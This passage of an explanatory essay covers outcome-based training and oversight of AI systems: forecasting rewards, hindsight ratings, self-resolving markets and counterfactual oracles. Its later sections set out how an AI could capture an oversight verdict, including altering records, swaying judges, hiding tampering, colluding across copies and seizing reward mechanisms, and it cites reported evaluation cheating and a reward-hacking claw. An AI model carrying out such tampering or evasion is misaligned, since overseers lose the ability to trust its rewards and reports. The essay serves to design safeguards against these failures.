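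The main alternative to judging an AI system by outcomes is to monitor it as it works. Developers commonly have a second model review an AI agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has found that this is becoming less reliable. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) report that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This makes outcomes more attractive as a check, but they can't replace monitoring, because a score given later can't block a harmful action the way a monitor can.

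### Rewarding accurate forecasts

The simplest design asks a model for a probability and compares it with the result. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The model's reward is

−(*p* − *y*)²

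A forecast of 80% loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% loses 0.25.

Under this rule, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. If that estimate is *q* and the model reports *p*, its expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. A rule based on the unsquared difference would reward exaggeration, as the table shows for a model whose estimate is 70%.

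| Forecast reported | Average loss, squared difference | Average loss, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model in five steps.

1. Take a resolved Polymarket question and pick a random date between its opening and its scheduled close.
2. Give the model the question and news headlines from before that date.
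3. Have the model reason and state a probability.
4. Score the answer against Polymarket's resolution, and adjust the model towards answers that scored better.
5. Move on to the next question in date order and never come back. On a second pass, the model would learn what happened instead of how to forecast.

Training used 10,000 Polymarket questions and, later, about 100,000 more generated by software. The test used 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. In the table, calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

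| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model's lead over o1, a much larger model, is less certain, because another trained version scored 0.192 and its lead over o1 could have been due to chance. In a trading simulation, the best model made $52 on bets costing $433, almost entirely on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. But it bought only one share per question, at roughly the last quoted price, so the result is weak evidence about larger bets.

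A good scoring rule can still produce bad forecasts if the training method distorts it. One standard method compares several answers to the same question and rescales their scores so that the gap between better and worse answers counts equally on every question. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model answers 0% once and 10% once. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and 0% scores better by 0.01. The tenth time, 10% scores better by 0.19, which is more than the other nine gaps combined. After rescaling, all ten gaps count the same, so training pushes the model towards 0%, the answer that scores better more often. With this method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the rescaling. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on outcomes, notes that Bereket and Leskovec also traced overconfidence to this step.

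The resolver's mistakes also affect the model's training. On the Ukraine mineral deal market, a forecast of 5% would have had a squared error of 0.0025 if Polymarket had resolved "no", but the false "yes" raised it to 0.9025. If such errors were common and predictable, a model would score best by forecasting the resolver's decision instead of the event.

Later work has scaled up the method. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error, and the model then beat one seven times larger. *FutureWorld* (2026) objects that the 2025 design supplied the articles, so the model never learned to look for evidence. FutureWorld instead trains on a live stream of questions, which also makes it much harder for the answer to leak into the evidence.

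*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and let it run its own searches during training. The model learned to search less, from 3.8 attempts per question to 2.25, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. It then scored 0.254 on 265 questions, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The saving is impressive, but the lead is tiny. Both models also did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25, so the questions must have been very hard for them.

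### Rewarding advice in hindsight

People often want advice from a chatbot rather than a probability. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shopper who needs an 8K television may give the highest rating to a chatbot that claims to have found one, and discover only after buying the television that the claim was false.

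Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, move the rating to a later point.

1. A shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A separate model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. A judge who knows the result compares two conversations and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversation.

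During training, a language model played the shopper and the judge and simulated the results. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers also scored how well each person had done. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

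| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for oversight, because anyone who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good.

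The experiment was an easy case, however, because participants spent no money of their own, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and the "outcome" was a fact in a product table. Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because letting people experience real ones would be slow and sometimes unethical, but the success of a new factory is harder to simulate reliably than a fact in a table. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to deceive if it doesn't see the chatbot's claims, because its errors then don't depend on those claims. This is a good argument that the method discourages flattery, but a chatbot could still learn to give bad advice from a simulator that is wrong about the world.

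### Predicting what a better-informed judge will think

Some questions have no outcome to wait for, such as whether a proof is sound or a safety plan is adequate. In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, the target is instead what a person would conclude after hearing all the relevant arguments.

One model predicts the person's final view, and a second writes an argument meant to move that view as far as possible from the prediction. The person reads the argument, the first model predicts again, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. Developers then keep the first model and discard the second.

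Suppose the predictor starts by giving an 80% probability that a drug is safe. Its opponent cites a study that found liver damage, and the prediction drops to 30%. The opponent now gains by moving it back up, so it points out that the patients in the study were already ill, and the prediction rises to 65%. If no further argument moves it, the process ends. Hubinger compares the result to a stable market price, because a trader could profit by making any argument that would still shift the price.

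The design needs an opponent that optimizes only its next argument. An opponent that plans ahead could release the facts in a misleading order. For example, it could use half of them to push a prediction from 50% to 10%, then the rest to push it to 90%. This moves the prediction by a total of 120 percentage points, compared with 40 from revealing everything at once. Hubinger hopes developers can detect such planning, and proposes letting the opponent question earlier versions of itself to expose lies.

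A harder problem, which Hubinger acknowledges, is that a settled opinion can be wrong. The opponent looks for arguments that are persuasive rather than relevant. It might quote two unusually large numbers from a list of 100 and imply a total of 2,500 when the real total is 1,000. A judge who can't add up the list has to rely on a later argument to expose the trick.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, stopping early if its last three predictions were within 20 percentage points of each other. Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points between their first and final answers, depending on the set of questions. The GPT models' averages ranged from a 1-point loss to a 2.7-point gain, and the Llama models'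 from a 0.9-point loss to a 5-point gain.

These results provide little evidence about Hubinger's proposal. The study had no human judge and did not train the models, so it tested whether a model corrects itself when someone argues with it. Some of the gain could have come from answering again, and the study did not compare the method with a plain request to reconsider. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both sides argued in good faith.

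### Paying forecasters according to a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the missing outcome with the last forecast in a sequence. Such a market could cover questions such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
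3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid, or pays, according to whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

If the final forecast gives "yes" a probability of *r*, someone who moves the forecast from *p* to *q* receives

*r* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose each point is worth $100 and someone raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. They gain about $25 if the market closes at 90% and lose about $34 if it closes at 20%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

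The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so their view should be the best available substitute for the truth. But a forecaster near the end could profit by misleading the last one. The flat fee prevents this by ensuring that several people with fresh evidence come between any scored forecaster and the end. If each person's evidence points the right way 90% of the time, 11 later forecasters are enough, by the paper's formula, to keep the distortion below one percentage point. If the evidence is right only 70% of the time, 45 are needed. An organiser who needed 11 and wanted about 20 scored forecasts would give the market a 1-in-31 chance of closing after each forecast.

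Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence. Several copies of one AI model would not have independent evidence, and Kota's results suggest that different models might not either. Other equilibria also exist, including one in which everyone repeats the opening forecast and earns nothing.

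The paper calls for experiments but reports none. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled it on final prices because the replications took too long. The market's accuracy is not evidence for the design, because traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payouts. The same work compares a market without outcomes to a financial bubble, in which prices depend only on other people's prices. Srinivasan and colleagues' option of placing trusted forecasters at the end would give the price a firmer basis, but the organiser would then need forecasters whose judgement it could trust.

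### Delay, rare disasters and missing comparisons

Even if everyone is honest, outcomes can arrive too late to be useful. A model that gives advice about the next five years will probably be out of use before anyone can score that advice. Training only on questions that have already resolved also creates a bias. If a question asks in January whether a minister will resign by December, only a "yes" can settle it by June, so training data collected in June would contain too many resignations. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

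Rare disasters provide too few outcomes to learn from. Suppose a type of accident has a 1% chance each year, and a model forecasts 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this tenfold error worsens the average score by only 0.000081. Forecasting 40% for an event with a 50% chance worsens it by more than 100 times as much. There is also a 37% chance that 100 such accident forecasts will pass without an accident, in which case the overconfident model scores better than one that correctly forecast 1%. Judging advice by its outcomes has the same problem, since a plan with a 1% chance of catastrophe will usually look like a success.

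Outcomes can also be observed only for the action someone took. In Liang and colleagues' study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they could not mark down a chatbot in their later ratings for talking them out of a good purchase. Forecasting both options doesn't solve this. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a government may adopt a health programme only when mortality is high. Suppose a programme cuts deaths by a fifth, and the government uses it only in bad years, when deaths fall from 1,000 to 800 as a result. If 500 people die in good years, the accurate forecasts are 800 deaths with the programme and 500 without it, which wrongly suggests that the programme increases deaths.

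Random choice can provide a baseline for judging an AI's advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give the example of an AI that recommends a research project. The funder pays for that project and for another drawn at random, then rewards the AI according to how much better its choice did. This is practical for small, repeated decisions, but not for one like a government's choice between war and peace.

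### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also affect the event it describes. If an AI publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An AI rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because a forecast of certain failure gets a perfect score if it guarantees the failure.

Scoring an AI by outcomes can penalize useful warnings. Suppose an AI gives a dam a 90% chance of collapsing, and engineers repair it in time. Under squared-error scoring, the AI loses 0.81 for a warning that may have saved lives. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions like this one.

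Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring an AI only when nobody has read its answer. They use "oracle" for an AI that can act only by answering questions, not for a blockchain data service. A random event hides the answer in, say, 1% of cases. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. In the other 99%, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward, whatever happens. Because the AI can earn a reward only when its answer influenced nobody, its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by mapping which events affect the reward. The dam warning would no longer lower the AI's score, because the AI would be scored only when the engineers never saw the warning.

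Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, a published forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would make if its forecasts were not published, and it stayed wrong about what they made after publication, as intended. If it had been rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts, its best forecast for the company in the example would have been 10.5, because publishing that forecast produces a profit of 10.5.

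The method makes learning slow. If 1% of answers stay hidden, 10,000 questions produce 100 rewards. People also have to leave some real warnings unread, which would be hard to defend if one of them had predicted a dam collapse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the AI's internal model of the world. This variant withholds no real warnings, but it depends on that model being accurate.

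Another condition is that when an answer is hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second AI, because the first could then base its forecast on how people would react to the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must still try the treatment when the answer is hidden, or there will be no result to score the forecast against. The automatic scorer must also be secure against manipulation, because an AI that could influence it would not need to forecast correctly.

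## Guarding AI oversight against capture of the verdict

An electricity company asks an AI system how to maintain its power lines more cheaply, and the system recommends replacing yearly inspections with repairs guided by sensors. Nobody at the company can tell whether this is safe, so the company and the AI's developer agree to watch for a specific harm, a blackout that cuts off more than 100,000 homes for over an hour. If no such blackout occurs within a year, the developer rewards the system in training. Anyone who captures the verdict on whether a blackout occurred can therefore get dangerous advice rewarded or prevent good advice from being rewarded.

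Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses this weakness. The post is about getting long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about rewards it receives soon. In August, developers ask the model to predict its own September forecast of an election. In September they ask it to predict its October forecast, and so on, and they reward each answer by how well it matches the next one. The election result in November settles the last forecast. Without that result, the forecasts could all agree with each other and still be wrong.

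Arun describes two threats to the check. In *reward signal capture*, AI systems take control of how rewards are calculated and given out. In *measurement tampering*, they falsify the measurements that determine the rewards, like a robber who steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera.

Some AI evaluations already depend on prediction market rulings. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores AI agents on Polymarket questions and describes the outcomes as "resolved trustlessly". But UMA's voters decide disputed questions, so an agent could score well by predicting the result of a captured vote instead of the event. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same risk for market prices.

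### Who could interfere at each stage

The table applies the stages of a market's resolution to the blackout example.

| Stage | The AI system | Its developer | A third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggests a definition that suits its plan | Argues for a high threshold | The electricity company excludes "planned" outages |
| Evidence | Alters outage records | Chooses flattering records | A rival causes a blackout |
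| First answer | Drafts a misleading report | Reports "no blackout" before the data are complete | Company staff leave out an embarrassing outage |
| Challenge | Talks an objector into giving up | Withholds data that objectors need | A rival objects only to delay the reward |
| Ruling | Influences the judges | Gives the judges a financial stake | Someone threatens or bribes a judge |
| Review | Hides traces of tampering | Picks a friendly reviewer | A government overrules the reviewer |

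These routes are extrapolations from prediction markets, not reports of attacks on a real scheme of this kind. The safeguards below are also extrapolations, except where a named author proposes them.

### Defining the harm

Under the definition in the example, twelve blackouts of 90,000 homes each would still earn the full reward, although customers might prefer one blackout of 110,000. If developers reward many systems on the same measure, training will favour plans that keep each outage just below the limit, even if nobody intends it.

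Arun gives a similar example from AI safety research. Suppose developers ask a model which auditing technique will best detect misaligned AI, then test its answer on models they deliberately made misaligned. The model gains by recommending a technique that works on those test models, even if the technique would miss real misalignment.

Timing could also cause disputes, as it did in the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale. If a blackout happens on December 31 and the power company finishes counting the affected homes in January, the two sides could disagree about whether it falls within the year. The definition needs a separate, later deadline for evidence and a rule for adding up smaller outages. Before the AI gives its advice, someone who would benefit from finding a loophole should look for one.

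*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) recommends judging advice by measures that people fix in advance, with the user's goal determining which measure counts. a16z crypto similarly proposes locking in an AI judge's instructions and sources before trading starts. Unlike an exchange, which must tell traders the exact rule, an electricity company could lodge its threshold with an auditor and tell the AI only to avoid large blackouts. This would make it harder for the AI to aim for 90,000 homes, at least until repeated rewards revealed the limit.

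Some harms are hard to define this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists "Will AI be misaligned?" among important questions, some of which it calls long-horizon or hard to resolve. For a harm like misalignment, choosing what to measure in its place may matter more than any later safeguard.

### Keeping the evidence out of reach

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to grasp an object with a claw while a person judged the result by camera. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which made the attempt look successful. More serious interference also occurs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and AISI (2026) reported that a model had tried to pressure a real software maintainer.

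The sensors that guide repairs should therefore not also count the blackouts. If they did, a false "all clear" would hide both the fault and the harm. Household meters and emergency call records would give two more counts, and the AI should not be able to edit either. The Paris thermometer bet shows why one count is not enough, since a single instrument decided it. The false edit to the Myrnohrad map suggests allowing time for corrections before anyone relies on a record.

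Arun also warns that the problem becomes much harder if the AI acts in the world between its forecast and the result. In the example, the system that recommends the plan should not also run the grid. Otherwise it could shut down factories to prevent a blackout that would count under the definition, which ignores such shutdowns. The record would be accurate and the verdict correct, as in the Coinbase case, but the AI would be rewarded for a harmful plan.

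An AI could also prevent the blackout by lying, for example by exaggerating a fault to make engineers work faster. Kazeev and Phan, who favour judging AI by outcomes, concede that a score based only on outcomes can't distinguish an honest answer from a beneficial lie. They would make honesty a condition that no good result can outweigh. Enforcing that condition requires a record of what the AI told people, as well as a count of blackouts.

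### Reporting the result and inviting challenges

A developer that wants to use the result in its next round of training has a reason to report it too early, as many Polymarket proposers do. The agreement should therefore name a reporter who gains nothing from the verdict and prevent anyone from reporting "no blackout" before the deadline for evidence.

Somebody who will object also has to see a wrong report in time, which did not happen in the Astros–Dodgers market. People who lost power would know about the blackout, but they probably wouldn't know that an AI's reward depended on how the company counted it. The company could publish the proposed verdict with the outage figures, accept objections without a bond and pay for those that expose an error.

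If objections were free, rivals who want to delay the reward would also file them. The company could require evidence, such as meter readings from the missing outage, instead of a bond, which would mainly deter householders. Some checks should also happen when nobody objects, because the most successful tampering leaves no signs for people to notice.

### Choosing the judges

Some of UMA's voters bet on the markets they decide, and the judges of an AI system might similarly own shares in its developer. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* is about the people who assess a developer's risks. One commenter on the post had heard that company leaders and safety staff receive equity. Another objected that AI companies may not have enough spare cash to replace the equity. Independent judges on a fixed cash fee would avoid most of this conflict of interest if they don't depend on the developer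 for their next job.

An AI can also influence judges without offering them anything. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al.) shows that current training methods give AI systems an incentive to make people's future preferences easier to satisfy. After a year of helpful daily advice from the AI, the electricity company's managers might come to regard an hour without power as normal. A judge who had never used the system would be less exposed to this influence.

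The company could therefore draw judges at random from a qualified pool shortly before the ruling. The judges should disclose any financial interest and explain their decision in writing. They should also decide without help from the system under review or close copies of it, since a panel that consults one model has little independence.

### Reviewing the ruling

A captured ruling needs an independent check. Liu and colleagues compare their appeals process to ordinary courts, where a higher level hears only selected cases. Their voters' stakes stay locked until the appeal period ends.

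A developer can go further and withhold the reward. It can also keep a copy of the model from before the reward and return to that copy if a reviewer finds tampering. But returning to it becomes expensive if the developer has spent months building on the newer model.

The developer should not choose the reviewer or decide which cases the reviewer sees. Kalshi corrected its settlement of the 49ers market after bad publicity, but an error in a private training process might never become public.

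### When capture pays

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the expected punishment. *Alignment as equilibrium design* applies this approach to AI training. For the blackout verdict, capture pays if

(chance of a good verdict with capture − chance without it) × reward > cost of capture + chance of detection × penalty

Suppose capture raises the chance of a favorable verdict from 0.2 to 0.7, the reward for that verdict is 100, and tampering reduces the payoff by 10. If reviewers catch the tampering, the penalty is 100, including any reward they take back. These numbers are illustrative, and the table changes one at a time.

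| Situation | Gain from capture | Cost plus expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of detection | 50 | 40 | Pays by 10 |
| 50% chance of detection | 50 | 60 | Loses 10 |
| 30% chance of detection, reward of 60 | 30 | 40 | Loses 10 |
| 30% chance of detection, tampering costs 30 | 50 | 60 | Loses 10 |
| 30% chance of detection, honest chance of 0.5 | 20 | 40 | Loses 20 |

Capturing the verdict breaks even at a 40% chance of detection. The last row shows that the incentive is strongest when a system's advice is bad, because a system with a sound plan will probably get a good verdict anyway. Reviewers with limited time should therefore concentrate on plans that independent forecasters expect to fail.

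A smaller reward discourages capture, but it may also discourage useful work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more obedient when the trainer can see it, but less helpful when it is out of sight or can find food elsewhere. By this reasoning, large rewards suit work that people can check and are riskiest for work they can't follow.

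The developer's and third parties' incentives to corrupt the verdict need separate calculations. If a good verdict would win the developer a $50 million contract, limiting the AI's reward does not reduce the developer's temptation. A rival gains from a bad verdict, so evidence that protects only against a false "no blackout" would still let the rival push for a false "blackout".

### Where the comparison with markets fails

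A corrupt voter can lose money, but an AI may have nothing to forfeit except the reward. Suppose reviewers catch half of all captures and only withhold the reward. Capture then earns the reward 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), which is worth 35, or 25 after subtracting 10 for tampering. Honest behaviour earns 20, so capture is still better for the AI by 5. Reviewers would have to catch more than 57% of captures to make honesty the better choice. A developer can penalise the model in further training, but it isn't clear that this deters a model the way losing $1 million deters a person.

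Copies of an AI can also act like a single attacker. Suppose ten copies advise ten electricity companies, and the same panel rules on all the results. One act of tampering that costs 10 could bring a total gain of 500. If the chance of detection is 50% and the developer penalises only the copy that tampered, with a penalty of 100, the expected cost is 60. If the developer penalises all ten copies 100 each, the expected cost rises to 510, which is more than the gain. UMA has a similar weakness when one stake protects several markets.

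Whether copies would cooperate depends on what training has led them to seek. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks reward-seeking models most likely care only about reward in their current training episode, but does not consider this settled. Such a copy, working on another task next December, would gain nothing by altering the meter data for an earlier task, though a model with longer-term aims might. Arun is unsure how serious collusion between a model and its future versions would be, since it is hard to shape the world just by answering the same forecasting question.

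The gain may have no upper limit either. Liu and colleagues' test requires a limit, which a market's open interest provides, but an AI that controlled its own rewards could keep collecting them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable AI would maximise its expected long-term reward by taking over the reward mechanism. A clean record in training would not rule this out, because the AI might recognise the opportunity only later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a system that optimises for a single action may be less likely to seize control than one that optimises for a whole episode.

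No penalty is large enough to offset an unlimited gain, so developers have to settle the question before the AI could gain that much power. Arun recommends using recursive forecasts mainly for events that will resolve well before any AI takeover. Measurements from just before a takeover would not be enough, because the last forecaster could expect the new rulers to change its reward soon afterwards. Developers could instead use early warning signs, such as the first failures of their control measures.

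The formula also assumes that somebody is weighing costs and benefits, but training can produce capture without this calculation. *Alignment as equilibrium design* stresses that its comparison with Becker's offender concerns which behaviour training reinforces, and does not claim that language models consciously deliberate. The model with the claw may have had no concept of deceiving anyone. Placing the claw in front of the camera earned a good score, so training reinforced that behaviour.

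This makes imperfect detection more dangerous in training than in a market. Suppose 100 recommendations receive good verdicts, 40 of them through tampering. Reviewers catch 20 of those 40, and the developer rewards the remaining 80 recommendations. A quarter of the rewarded recommendations then involve tampering that reviewers missed. Over many rounds, this could teach a model to tamper less visibly. A developer that finds one captured verdict should therefore look for the weakness that allowed it and recheck earlier verdicts before training continues.

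### What developers can control

Developers have some advantages over an exchange, since they choose the training questions and can use events that are already over. Turtel and colleagues point out that their resolver has information that did not exist at the time of the forecast, whereas a model that judges another model's answer works from the same evidence as that model. If the event is over and its record is secure, nothing the model writes can change what happened. One reader of Arun's post suggested, as a simpler alternative, training on events that happened between the end of the model's original data and the present day.

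This removes most opportunities for capture during training, although a false historical ruling would still train the model on a wrong answer. The same reader was unsure whether it would address Arun's concern that a model rewarded only for short-term results may not try its best on a distant question. Past events also can't show whether a new maintenance plan will work. A developer could train the model on old outages and use the one-year verdict only to decide whether to keep using the model. The model would then have less to gain from capturing the verdict, but the developer would still want a favourable one.

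A developer can also wait longer than a prediction market before settling a verdict, because traders need their money back, while a reward can arrive six months late without harming the model. But the developer learns more slowly and may have replaced the model by then.

Another option is to audit a random sample of verdicts. Suppose auditors detect 80% of the tampering in the verdicts they examine. They would have to examine half of all verdicts to reach the 40% break-even point in the earlier example. If the penalty were 400 instead of 100, the break-even point would fall to 10% and they would have to examine only one verdict in eight. Large penalties are more credible against a developer, which has money and a reputation to lose, than against its model.

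AISI's experience shows that audits can work but take a lot of work. Its staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and as far as they know, no model has cheated undetected in those results. When asked, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, so auditors need records of what a model did. AISI expects that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve.

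Many everyday tasks may not need such elaborate protection. *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* argues that clear, easy measurements of short-term results are often enough to prevent most low-stakes oversight failures. Its example is an AI that runs a power plant, where the main risk is a concrete failure such as not generating electricity. An electricity company could check many parts of a maintenance plan this way each week. The yearly verdict would then matter mainly for rare failures that the weekly checks can't detect.

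Kazeev and Phan make a broader case for outcomes, writing that an outcome "cannot be flattered", unlike a person who rates answers. But someone still has to decide whether a blackout counts, and that person can be flattered. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge a gap between outcomes and measurements, and expect advance registration, good scoring rules and supervision of the AI's working process to narrow it.

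*MONA* (2025) argues that making approval depend more on results generally produces higher measured rewards but less safety, because the AI may find strategies that people can't understand. An overseer can instead approve each step according to whether it seems likely to help, perhaps after commissioning research or opening a prediction market. The electricity company could reward the AI now, using the market's estimate of the blackout risk, so the AI would have no later reward to protect. But someone would still have to rule on the blackout a year later to settle the market, and traders who expected a false ruling would build it into the price.
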